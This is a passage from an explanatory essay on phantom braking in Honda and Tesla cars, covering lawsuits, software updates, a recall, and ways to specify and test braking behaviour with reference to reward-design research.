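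The undecided claim has no known outcome. The owners could seek a new trial, settle or drop the claim. Their law firm, Gibbs Mura, still listed the case as active in mid-2026 on its page *Honda Accord and CR-V Automatic Braking Lawsuit*. Accounts of the verdict cover only California and New York, although Fitzgerald had certified classes in several other states, including Florida and Ohio.

#### Other suits against Honda

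Owners in other cases have lost claims for reasons unrelated to how the cars brake. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several warranty claims because the buyers had not said that they gave Honda a chance to repair their cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Honda Trims Claims in Automatic Brake System Defect Class Action* (2025). The judge allowed their consumer protection claims to proceed. The repair requirement is a problem for many owners, who told NHTSA that dealers had called the braking normal, because an owner who hears that has little reason to request a repair.

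A year earlier, a judge had dismissed all but one claim over unintended braking and faulty dashboards in the Pilot, Odyssey and Passport, but let the owners revise their case (Bloomberg Law, 2024, *Honda Escapes Claims Over Defective Brakes, Dashboards for Now*). The surviving claim was for breach of the implied warranty of merchantability under South Carolina law. Honda has argued in California's Santa Barbara Superior Court that federal law bars a buyer's claim that the company fraudulently concealed problems with the braking system.

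### A software update with two explanations

Less than four months after the verdict, Honda announced new software for the models in the trial. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a dealer bulletin dated July 24, stated that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. It covered 2018–2020 Accords and all 2017–2019 CR-Vs except the basic LX version. Blank (2026), Honda's manager of campaigns and recalls, gave dealers the same cause in a memo also titled *Product Update* and told them to expect owners to be notified from late August. The repair takes about 18 minutes and needs no parts.

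A week later Honda replaced the bulletin and dropped the reference to programming issues. In the second version, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) of July 31, Honda wrote that the software would "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows. The update also listed two systems the first bulletin had not mentioned, adaptive cruise control and one that helps keep the car on the road.

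The minimum software versions are the same in both bulletins, so the new wording does not seem to reflect a software change. Honda may have corrected an incomplete description. It may also have wanted to avoid language that sounded like an admission of a safety defect, which it would have had to report to NHTSA. Its only explanation was that it had updated the information.

The first description presents the deceleration as an error and the second presents the new software as an improvement that drivers will like, but both could be accurate. If Honda had set a braking threshold too low, its engineers could call that a programming mistake, while owners would notice only that the car brakes less often with the new software.

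The update is good evidence that Honda could change this behaviour cheaply in cars up to nine years old. It is weaker evidence that the old software was defective, because the bulletins do not give rates of false braking or missed hazards before and after the update. If the new software brakes less often only because its threshold for braking is higher, it could resemble version C in the table above. The owners might also be unable to use the update at a second trial, because federal rules generally bar the use of later repairs to prove a defect. The rules exist so that companies are not discouraged from making repairs.

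The update also excludes many of the cars NHTSA is investigating, including 2020–2022 CR-Vs and 2021–2022 Accords, so the owner whose 2021 Accord brakes at two shadowed bridges would not be eligible.

### Lawsuits against Tesla

Tesla owners have also sued over phantom braking, but with less success in the United States. Jose Alvarez Toledo, a Model 3 owner, filed a proposed class action in California in August 2022, accusing Tesla of concealing the problem. Shook described the Honda trial as probably the first class trial over driver assistance or autonomous technology. If so, no American jury had decided a class claim against Tesla over phantom braking by the spring of 2026.

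On October 16, 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California bring class claims over the company's statements about self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The case was not about phantom braking, but losing class status could be just as damaging to a phantom-braking suit, because a buyer who overpaid by $1,000 is unlikely to sue a carmaker alone.

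In Australia, owners of the Model 3 and Model Y have brought a class action alleging that Tesla misled them about phantom braking and the cars' range and self-driving ability. Levine (2025), in *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update*, reports that the case was still active in August 2026, with no settlement. The Federal Court had given Tesla until July 31 to finish handing over evidence and scheduled another hearing for September 1.

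In July 2022 *Der Spiegel* reported that a Munich court had ordered Tesla to refund most of the €112,000 a woman had paid for a Model X. A technical expert had found that the car did not reliably recognise obstacles such as a narrowing at roadworks and sometimes braked unnecessarily. Tesla argued that it had not designed Autopilot for city traffic, but the court said drivers could not be expected to keep switching the system on and off as conditions changed, because doing so would distract them from the road.

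## Missing preference or ordinary error

The lawsuits over phantom braking concern what carmakers owe their customers, which is a separate question from why the cars behave this way. Engineers may have built the cars to a specification that omitted something drivers care about, or the cars may have failed to meet a sound specification.

The case for an omission has three steps:

1. The cars met the stated safety requirements.
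2. Many users found the braking unacceptable.
3. The best explanation is that users hold preferences that the specification left out.

The third step is an inference from the first two, so it is only as strong as the rival explanations are weak.

The first step, that the cars met their requirements, is also uncertain. No federal standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) was binding when the cars were built, so the Teslas' requirements were mostly rating tests. Tesla has not published its internal requirements. Honda's internal specification called any false positive unacceptable, and its cars did not meet that standard. The second step, that drivers objected, is better supported. The 25,900 reports in the Tesla case show that many did, though not what share of owners they represent.

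### Failing at a goal and having the wrong goal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design went wrong. In one kind, the designer writes the wrong objective, and the system would behave badly even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data. In another, the objective is right and the system would behave well if its beliefs were accurate, but it behaves badly because of poor training data or too simple a model. In an intermediate case, the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot practically check for it often.

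Phantom braking could occur because the cost function has no penalty for needless slowing, or because a good cost function receives wrong input, such as a shadow labelled as a wall. A case between these two is also realistic, because an engineer who watches a recording can usually tell that a slowdown was needless, but nobody can watch every hour that customers drive.

The car industry standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) makes a similar distinction between "insufficiencies of specification" and "performance insufficiencies".

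*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective, because the model is finite, the data are limited and imperfect, and training stops before reaching the best possible result. Even a car with a perfect specification would therefore sometimes brake needlessly, so a complaint alone cannot show that the specification was wrong.

### How designers leave things out

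*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers write reward functions for self-driving software. A reward function scores each moment of a drive so that the software can learn to earn the highest total. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the paper's points also apply to planners that minimise cost.

A good reward function for driving would have to cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. The software isn't optimized for anything the designer omits. For example, if the function rewards progress and ignores passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate and brake jerkily.

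Knox and colleagues proposed checking whether a reward function scores one drive higher than another when people agree that it is better. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven rated the crash higher. By their estimate, none of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

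These results show that experts can publish an objective with a very large gap in it. They came from research systems, so they are not evidence that carmakers make the same mistakes. The functions also erred in the opposite direction from phantom braking, because they penalised collisions far too little.

Of the 19 publications in the review, 13 also rewarded particular ways of driving instead of results. One rewarded the car for increasing its distance from other vehicles. This reward could itself cause needless slowing, because the car would receive more reward for dropping back from a vehicle already far ahead.

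The same check is useful for phantom braking. Suppose a cost function counts only collisions and travel time. A car travelling at 67 mph loses 15 mph in two seconds for no reason, then takes four seconds to regain it. This leaves the car about 20 metres, or 0.7 seconds, behind where it would have been. The function ranks the smooth drive higher, so it passes the check. But it treats a slowdown that frightens the driver as no worse than a 0.7-second wait at a red light, so even a tiny estimated gain in safety would outweigh it.

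### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

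"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot earns its reward only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms, and a worker who ignores them may lose pay, a job or a reputation.

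A taxi driver who brakes hard on an empty road breaks an implied term of the agreement with the passenger. The warranty of merchantability gives a car buyer similar protection, but only in court, long after the braking. The car's software does not include implied terms unless engineers program them or it learns them from training data.

The comparison also explains why designers might neglect something they know about. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to driving. Designers can fairly easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers.

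AEB fits this pattern. A rating body can easily count the targets a car stops for, but deciding whether a stop on a real road was needless takes video and a reviewer. The theory suggests that it can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable task so that the other task isn't neglected. That remedy is awkward for AEB because the measurable task is preventing collisions.

None of this proves that a gap in the specification caused the complaints. The theory shows that such gaps are normal, so a missing preference is a plausible explanation, but it still has to explain the complaints better than the alternatives do.

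### Did the cars simply misperceive the road?

Misperception is the simplest alternative explanation. If a car brakes because it wrongly detects an imminent collision, the error doesn't require a missing preference, since its maker and driver both want it to brake for real obstacles. The evidence for this explanation is good. The 148 Tesla recordings classed as false slowdowns show mistakes by the reviewers' own standards, and many drivers mentioned shadows. But shadows do not explain every case. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11541317* (2023), the owner of a 2021 Model 3 reports eight abrupt slowdowns on a clear Utah interstate with no shadows on the road.

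But a perception error explains only why the system was uncertain about what was ahead. Whether the car braked at that level of uncertainty also depended on the threshold its engineers chose.

This reply is convincing for borderline detections. It fails when the software was confident and wrong, because no sensible threshold would have prevented the braking. Sorting the complaints into these two groups would require knowing the confidence the software assigned to each object, which Tesla and Honda have not published.

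### Hadn't engineers already ruled it out?

Regulators, a standards body and at least one carmaker had thought about needless braking. The UN regulation already included tests for false reactions in 2020. ISO (2019), a forerunner of ISO 21448 published two years before Tesla stopped fitting radar, had an annex on how to define and validate an acceptable false alarm rate for AEB. The annex was only an example for guidance, but any carmaker could have read it. Honda's specification went further and allowed no false positives.

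Even so, a rule against false activation covers only part of what drivers object to. It does not address, for example, whether the car repeats its mistakes at the same place or brakes with a truck close behind. Rules for AEB also do not apply to cruise control, the subject of NHTSA's final description of the Tesla defect. The objection therefore refutes the claim that engineers had overlooked needless braking altogether, but not the narrower claim that the public requirements omitted much of what makes it bad for drivers.

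### Too little weight

Engineers may also have included a penalty for needless braking but made it too small. Knox and colleagues describe a way to test for this by offering people a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose a driver can take a detour that adds 30 seconds, or stay on a road with a 50% chance of one needless slowdown. If the driver finds the two equally attractive, one slowdown is as bad as 60 seconds of delay. The cost function described above treats it as equal to 0.7 seconds, which is too small by a factor of roughly 90.

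A driver would hardly notice the difference between a missing penalty and one that is 90 times too small. The difference matters to engineers because they have to discover a missing preference, but only need to measure one that is already in the formula.

Measurement seems to be rare, at least in research. Eight of the teams whose work Knox and colleagues reviewed explained how they designed their reward functions, and all eight adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such trials could easily miss a rare slowdown.

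This objection largely succeeds. The complaints are at least as consistent with a preference that was given too little weight as with one that was left out, and only the carmakers' internal documents could show which happened.

### Unusual or mistaken complainants

People who complain are not typical owners, and NHTSA linked surges in the Tesla complaints to publicity. However, an owner whose car has never braked needlessly has nothing to report, and might object just as strongly if it did.

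Some drivers also put up with behaviour they do not want. One driver in the study by Suryana and colleagues pressed the brake when the car slowed too late for a stop sign, and so had never felt unsafe.

Complaints can therefore establish that a preference exists, but not how common or strong it is. Setting a threshold requires knowing its strength. A better method would be to show the same recordings to a random sample of owners and ask them to rate each slowdown.

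Carmakers often suggest that owners have misunderstood the system, but a warning in the manual does not make phantom braking acceptable. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11539718* (2023), a Model 3 owner writes that Tesla kept quoting the manual and implied that any resulting accident would be the owner's fault.

A better version of the objection is that owners might accept some needless braking if they understood that reducing it could mean more missed hazards. Drivers sometimes change their minds about automation. Another of Suryana and colleagues' participants was puzzled when Autopilot chose a lane that did not look faster, but about ten seconds later saw that it was. This happened often enough to convince the driver that it was not a coincidence.

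Phantom braking gives drivers no such confirmation, because nothing appears on the road. Some drivers want more information. The owner in *NHTSA Complaint #11604996* asked Tesla to be more open about how it was fixing the problem and to let drivers turn off the traffic-aware part of cruise control until it was fixed. But the carmakers have not published the error rates that owners would need to judge the trade-off.

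### Two questions for sorting the cases

To separate these explanations, it helps to ask whether perfect perception would remove the complaint and whether the behaviour broke a written requirement. Perfect perception here means that the software knows what every nearby object is, where it is and how fast it is moving, but not what people will do next.

| | Broke a written requirement | Broke no known written requirement |
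|---|---|---|
| **Perfect perception would remove the complaint** | Tesla's software fault of October 2021 | Cruise control slowing for a shadow |
| **Perfect perception would not remove it** | Slowing to a wrong speed limit from a stored map | Braking hard for real traffic while the driver was already braking |

The software fault, a lost connection between two chips, is an ordinary error that nobody intended.

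Slowing for a shadow is also a perception error, but no public test forbids it. Its place in the table depends on documents that outsiders rarely see. The Accord's braking at two shadowed bridges would move to the left-hand column if Honda's ban on false positives applied to that car, and Tesla may have a similar rule.

Unlike a perception error, a wrong speed limit in the map can slow a car whose sensors read the road correctly, if its software gives the map priority over road signs. The slowdown violates a requirement to follow the legal limit. But if the engineers wrote "follow the limit in the map" instead, the car did what they specified, and the error is in the specification.

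Some Tesla complaints look like this. The Model 3 owner whom Tesla referred to the manual had set the cruise control to 73 mph on Interstate 4, with no car ahead, when the setting dropped to 35. It was the fourth such event. *NHTSA Complaint #11580378* describes a 2022 Model Y whose set speed fell instantly from 70 to 40 mph on an interstate. Neither owner identified a cause, but the change in set speed suggests the speed-limit software was responsible, since a car can slow for an obstacle without changing the setting.

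The cameras can cause the same symptom. According to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11693777* (2025), a 2026 Model Y misread an Illinois road sign bearing the numbers 83 and 60 and changed its speed to 60 mph. Perfect perception would have prevented this error, so it belongs in the top row.

The bottom right-hand cell contains the best evidence for a missing preference. The CR-V that stopped abruptly behind slowing traffic had detected real vehicles, and its driver was already braking. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11669773* (2025), the owner of a manual 2020 Accord similarly reports that the car stops dead when the vehicle ahead turns into a driveway, although the driver is already slowing by engine braking. The owner suspects the system does not register this as braking.

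Both drivers wanted the car not to intervene while they were handling the situation adequately. Perhaps no one had specified that preference. But here too there is another possible explanation. The Accord's software may have predicted that the turning vehicle would stay in the lane. In that case, better prediction would remove the complaint without any change to the specification.

Nobody has sorted the complaints this way, so the number in each cell is unknown. The typical Tesla complaint, about slowing on an empty road, seems to belong in the top row or with the cases of wrong speed limits. Most of the evidence therefore fits perception and map errors, probably made worse by too small a penalty for needless braking, and does not require a missing preference.

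### When Tesla's software copied a bad habit

Drivers' unspecified preferences are not always a good guide to how engineers should program a car. Many American drivers roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal. In October 2020, Tesla gave testers of its Full Self-Driving software a feature that did the same.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes the feature precisely. The car could pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph, but only if:

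- the driver had enabled the feature in the settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was already travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists
- it had sufficient visibility
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. It disabled the feature in 53,822 cars through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the feature, but its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called it a safety defect.

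This is almost the reverse of phantom braking. The driver had chosen the feature and it worked as designed, but it led to a recall even though no crashes had been reported. The Tesla investigation produced thousands of reports of braking that nobody had chosen, and it ended without a recall.

Some drivers missed the feature. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's participants said full stops made the driving less natural, and another was using the system less because the car sat at stop signs for so long. The stop itself probably accounts for little of that delay. With gentle braking and acceleration of 1.5 m/s², stopping completely takes less than two seconds longer than rolling through at 5.6 mph. The rest is hesitation, which Tesla could reduce without breaking the law.

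Safety is also a good reason for the law. Two of Tesla's conditions depended on the car detecting other people, so a pedestrian the cameras missed would not have stopped it from rolling. A compulsory stop gives the car and the pedestrian more time to correct that mistake. The absence of crashes over 15 months is weak evidence against this, because the recall report does not state how many rolling stops the cars made.

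A common preference does not settle what a car should do. The preference for rolling stops was real and Tesla had specified it carefully, but it conflicted with a law that protects people outside the car. No law requires a car to slow on an empty highway, so the preference against braking for shadows does not have this conflict.

Following the law does not settle everything either. Knox and colleagues point out that obedience is hard to express in a reward function, because laws vary by region and penalties come as fines, lost time or even prison. Drivers also sometimes think breaking a rule is safer. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's participants switched Autopilot off when they had to exceed the speed limit to get around another car safely.

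NHTSA has since made legality central to an investigation. Its 2025 letter to Tesla about traffic violations defines the alleged defect as responses to signals, signs and lane markings that may break traffic law. The definition also covers failing to give drivers adequate and timely indications of what the car is about to do, information that drivers who complain of phantom braking often lack.

### Whose preferences should count?

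The people affected by a car's braking do not always want the same thing. Passengers may object to a system the driver accepts, as one participant's wife did in Nordhoff and De Winter's study. A driver's wishes can also change from trip to trip. Several participants turned FSD Beta off when they were in a hurry because it was too cautious.

Suppose a car detects something doubtful ahead, and engineers are considering three designs. The car could warn the driver and leave the braking to them. It could slow gently on weak evidence, which would happen often. Or it could brake hard on strong evidence only, which would be rare. Here is one plausible set of rankings:

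| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Warning only | Hard but rare braking | Gentle but frequent slowing |
| Passenger | Hard but rare braking | Gentle but frequent slowing | Warning only |
| Driver behind | Gentle but frequent slowing | Warning only | Hard but rare braking |

The driver wants to stay in control. The passenger does not trust the driver to react and wants the car to brake by itself, though not too often. The driver of the car behind mainly wants to avoid a sudden stop.

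A majority prefers a warning to hard braking, hard braking to gentle slowing, and gentle slowing to a warning. So whichever design the engineers choose, two of the three people would prefer another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a more general result from economics, that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own good. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with it.

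That judgement can reasonably be based on who can avoid the risk. A driver can switch off cruise control, and a passenger can ask the driver to do so. The driver behind did not choose the system and can only leave more room. This is a good reason to put the safety of people outside the car before the comfort of those inside. It also fits the rolling-stop recall, where the driver could not consent on behalf of pedestrians.

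People outside the car also have conflicting interests, so it is unclear where engineers should set the braking threshold. A child hidden behind a parked van is safer if the car brakes on weak evidence, while a motorcyclist following the car is safer if it waits for stronger evidence. Slowing for a shadow on an empty highway helps no one, so it involves no such conflict.

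## Ways to write the expectation into a specification

People should readily agree that a car must not slow for a shadow on an empty highway, but that requirement is harder to write because the software can't be certain that the shadow is only a shadow. Honda's internal ban on false positives left open how to trade them off against missed hazards, which a usable specification has to settle or at least make explicit.

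### A limit on needless braking per kilometre

The most direct requirement is a maximum rate, such as one needless stop per 100,000 km. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would then experience one about every seven years.

Checking such a limit takes a lot of driving. If a car brakes needlessly r times per kilometre on average, and the events are independent, its chance of completing N kilometres without one is e^(−rN). The tester picks a distance at which a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

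N = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 km

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) traces this formula to ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the same factor of 3 for fatal accidents. The factor rises to 9.2 for 99.99% confidence.

One needless stop fails the test. The carmaker can't simply keep driving to make up for it, because the extra attempts would give a bad car more than a 5% chance of passing. It has to start a new test, and first modify the system if the event was serious enough. This is hard on good cars too. A car that brakes needlessly once per 200,000 km is twice as good as the limit requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing. The tester can make the test fairer by deciding in advance to allow a few events and driving further:

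| Needless stops allowed | Distance required | Chance that a car twice as good as the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 km | 22% |
| 3 | 775,000 km | 46% |
| 10 | 1.7 million km | 77% |

A carmaker can cover these distances using its customers' cars. Ten thousand customers who each drive 40 km a day cover 400,000 km daily, and the carmaker can collect the data without the system braking. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a learned emergency braking system that ran in "shadow mode" for its first 10 million km, recording when it would have braked without applying the brakes. Specialists reviewed every recorded decision by hand, and others checked their verdicts independently. A system exactly at the limit of one false decision per 100,000 km would have made about 100 over that distance, enough to estimate its rate fairly precisely.

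Deciding which events were needless is harder than collecting the kilometres. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) explains that test engineers often rely on personal judgement, which can introduce systematic bias. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have been needless or may have prevented the collision. Shadow mode removes part of this difficulty, but the driver may still brake and avoid the hazard. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, instead apply fixed criteria, including a check on time to collision, to recorded data from city buses. Fixed criteria make classification consistent, but a flawed criterion can misclassify all similar events.

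#### What happens after a software update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test driving supports a reliability claim only for the software version that was driven. Carmakers change their software often, and on a strict reading they would have to start accumulating test driving again after every update to support such a claim.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much of the old evidence a carmaker can keep. Its example is a claim, with 95% confidence, that a car causes no more than about one death per 92 million miles. Under the paper's cautious assumptions, the first version needs 69 million miles without a death. The distance for the second version depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the first:

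- If the assessor is certain, it needs no further miles.
- At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million.
- At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did.

Small doubts about an update therefore add a lot of testing. At 80% confidence in the update, an assessor would do better to ignore the old miles and test the new version from scratch. A carmaker can reduce the doubt by running stored recordings through the new software, but they contain only what the cameras recorded while the old software was driving.

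Changes in the surroundings raise the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that drives in the same city in different seasons. It warns that reusing all earlier evidence leads to overconfidence, while discarding it wastes expensive testing. This matters for phantom braking because a car tested in June has driven through few of the long shadows that are common in December.

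Even a well-tested limit on the rate of phantom braking leaves out much of what drivers object to. It counts a brief loss of 10 mph the same as a full stop, unless the specification sets separate limits by severity. A carmaker can also meet the limit by making the car brake less for everything, so the specification needs a limit on missed hazards too.

### A price for needless braking

Engineers can instead give needless braking a price in the cost function and let the software weigh it against the danger. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an obstacle is real, and that missing a real one costs 1,000. Driving on then has an expected cost of 0.001 × 1,000, or 1. By the threshold calculation for braking, the decision depends on the price:

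| Price of a needless stop | Expected cost of braking | Expected cost of driving on | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Brake |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Drive on |

The small difference between braking penalties of 0.5 and 2 has large effects over many drives. If a fleet meets a million such situations in a year, 1,000 of the obstacles are real. With a penalty of 0.5, the cars brake every time and make 999,000 needless stops. If the penalty is 2, they never brake, so they hit all 1,000 real obstacles. If one collision in 100 is fatal, the higher penalty leads to ten deaths a year.

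Needless stops can also kill, so the lower price isn't necessarily right. If one in 100,000 led to a fatal rear-end crash, the 999,000 stops would also kill about ten people. The Tesla investigation found no deaths in 25,900 reports, but that is too few reports to rule out a rate ten times as high. Whoever sets the price is making a life-and-death decision on weak evidence and should have to publish their reasoning.

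Annoyance alone may justify only a low price for each needless stop. Suppose a missed hazard costs $1 million on average, so one unit in the table is worth $1,000. A buyer who would pay $1,000 to avoid one needless stop a month for ten years values avoiding each stop at about $8, or 0.008 units. These figures are invented, and a frightened driver might put the value much higher. But anyone defending a price of 2 would probably have to rely on the danger to following traffic or the harm done when drivers switch the system off.

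A braking penalty can also vary with the circumstances, so it can capture expectations that a simple rate limit misses. It could rise when a truck is close behind, or at a bridge where the car has already braked needlessly. However, if a truck raises the penalty from 0.5 to 2, the car will drive on towards a possible pedestrian when it would otherwise have stopped. Engineers who set such a penalty are therefore deciding how to divide the risk between the pedestrian and the people who might be hurt in a rear-end crash.

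Another option is to score the two errors separately. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* reports one score for how well the system reduces collisions and another for the severity of false activations. Readers can then see whether one improved while the other got worse, though someone still has to choose between two versions if neither is better on both. The simulation used to produce the scores replays other road users' original movements, so it can't show how a following driver would react to needless braking.

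### Slowing a little while the evidence builds up

A car doesn't have to choose between full braking and none. In the earlier highway example, a car travelling at 67 mph detected a possible stationary object 60 metres ahead. Suppose it needs half a second to confirm the object and can then brake at 9 m/s²:

| What the car does in the first half second | Speed lost if nothing is there | Result if the object is real |
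|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | None | Hits it at about 21 mph |
| Slows at 3 m/s² | 3.4 mph | Stops just in time |
| Brakes at 9 m/s² | 10 mph | Stops with 10 metres to spare |

Slowing early keeps most of the benefit of braking while losing a third as much speed. The car can't slow much more gently, though, because at 0.25 g, the limit in the American false-activation tests, it would still hit the object at about 8 mph.

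Waiting for more evidence without slowing can let avoidable collisions happen. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests, in simulation, a last-resort braking system that requires evidence from several consecutive sensor scans. When something crossed the car's path but would not have caused a collision, the system braked needlessly in only 799 of 71,497 trials, or 1.1%. But it braked in 26,276 of the 34,663 avoidable crossing collisions, missing about a quarter. The design leaves objects that stay visible for longer to the main driving system. That is reasonable if the main system is reliable, but in a car that relied on this system alone, the low false-alarm rate would not justify the missed collisions.

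Harsh backup systems have the opposite weakness. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) reviews designs in which a separate safety system checks the main one and takes over if it predicts a collision. If the safety system detects an object that isn't there, its hard braking makes the car less safe. One remedy in the review is to restrict the main system to routes through space that both systems classify as free. The car can then respond early and smoothly to an object that may not be there, without switching abruptly to the backup.

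Graded slowing can make mild needless slowdowns more common, as with the planner described earlier, so engineers would need to limit how often the car slows as well as how sharply. A warning used as a first step can also be intrusive, because the American standard, published in the eCFR, requires the collision warning to be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the cabin noise. That would be hard to tolerate several times a day.

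### Rules in order of priority

Putting comfort and danger on a single scale means that enough comfort can outweigh some danger, which many people would reject. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, propose ranking the rules instead. They developed the method for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

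A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority. This order is a "pre-order", so some rules may be tied or unranked against each other. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, for example by the speed of an impact or the time spent over the speed limit. The order of the rules determines an order among the outcomes.

A simple rulebook might rank avoiding people first, avoiding vehicles second, obeying traffic law third, avoiding needless braking fourth and arriving on time last. To compare two outcomes, the software starts with the first rule and moves to the next only if the outcomes tie. If the software correctly identifies the object ahead as a shadow, braking and driving on tie on the first three rules. Braking would violate the fourth, so the car drives on. The drivers' expectation is now an explicit rule in the specification, so a regulator can read it and dispute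 its rank.

The difficulty comes back when the car is unsure. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that the shadow is a person. The first rule then very slightly favors braking, so the car brakes without considering the lower rules. Strict priorities combined with probabilities would produce phantom braking at almost every shadow. Engineers can avoid this by treating risks below some level as zero, but choosing that level is the same decision as choosing how much weight to give a small risk against an unnecessary stop. The rulebook helps with the order of the rules, but engineers still have to choose a number.

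Rules can't correct a car's detection errors. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that rule-based methods for keeping a safe distance from other road users, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, can guarantee safety only with respect to the objects the car has detected. An object detected in error would trigger the rules just as a real one does.

### Learning from overrides and comparisons

Few drivers could put a number on how much a needless stop bothers them, but many press the accelerator when one happens. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested a cruise control that learns from such corrections. It uses a map to slow for bends and lower speed limits, so it often slows when there is no visible hazard.

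The software moves each of the driver's pedal corrections earlier, by up to three seconds, because people react late. It then averages the driver's speed with its own, because people tend to overcorrect. Suppose a wrong map entry makes the car slow from 65 to 45 mph at one spot, and the driver holds 65 with the accelerator. Ignoring the smoothing, the car would slow to 55 on the next drive, then 60, then 62.5. This comes close to meeting the expectation that a car should not repeat a mistake at the same harmless place.

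The researchers, most of whom work for Porsche, tested it with 43 people in a moving simulator on a 4.5 km country road. Everyone drove the ordinary version first and the learning version second:

| Measure | Ordinary version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speed, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any correction active | 55% | 23% |

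Forty of the 43 participants preferred the learning version's speed. They all drove the versions in the same order, so the practice they had gained by the second version could explain part of the improvement. They were also regular users of driver assistance, recruited internally. But the large fall in corrections suggests that the method picked up real preferences.

The software also treated every correction as a preference, including accidental ones, which drivers found irritating to undo. It could also learn to drive faster than the posted limit. Schwager and colleagues recommend learning only from corrections that a driver makes consistently over several drives. The method also needs to exclude emergency braking. If a driver overrode a correct stop beside a parked van and the car learned from it, the car would brake less if a child later stepped out.

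#### When drivers correct the car too late

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 real takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers 30 seconds before and after the driver or safety tester took control. Most takeovers concerned navigation, lane changes or obstacles. Braking, traffic signals and all other issues together made up about 8%.

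Ren and colleagues argue that drivers often take over too late, and sometimes without good reason. They generated alternatives to each recorded drive, some by starting the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and others by varying the car's plans, and a second network scored them. If an alternative scored clearly better than what had happened in the six seconds before a takeover, they used it as the new training example.

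They then tested the driving software in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original software succeeded in 70.9% of them, software trained to copy the human drivers in 75.3%, and the new method in 81.6%. Direct copying did worse than the original software in two of the five types of scene, including those where another vehicle cut in. More correction did not always help either, since replacing 78% of the examples gave a lower success rate than replacing 34% in a separate comparison.

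These are good results for safety, but they show little about phantom braking. A drive succeeded if the software produced a valid path and the car avoided vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. None of the checks directly penalised needless slowing, which is what drivers complain about. In one example, the improved car correctly braked earlier and harder for a pedestrian, but the same tendency could cause needless braking elsewhere.

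#### What an override means

A driver may press the accelerator because the road is clear, the car is braking too hard or a truck is close behind. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines the driver's action with an explanation in the driver's own words. A language model uses both to infer which features of the situation mattered, such as speed or the distance to cones, vehicles and puddles. If a driver steers around a puddle and says so, the car does not mistakenly learn to stay further from a nearby cone.

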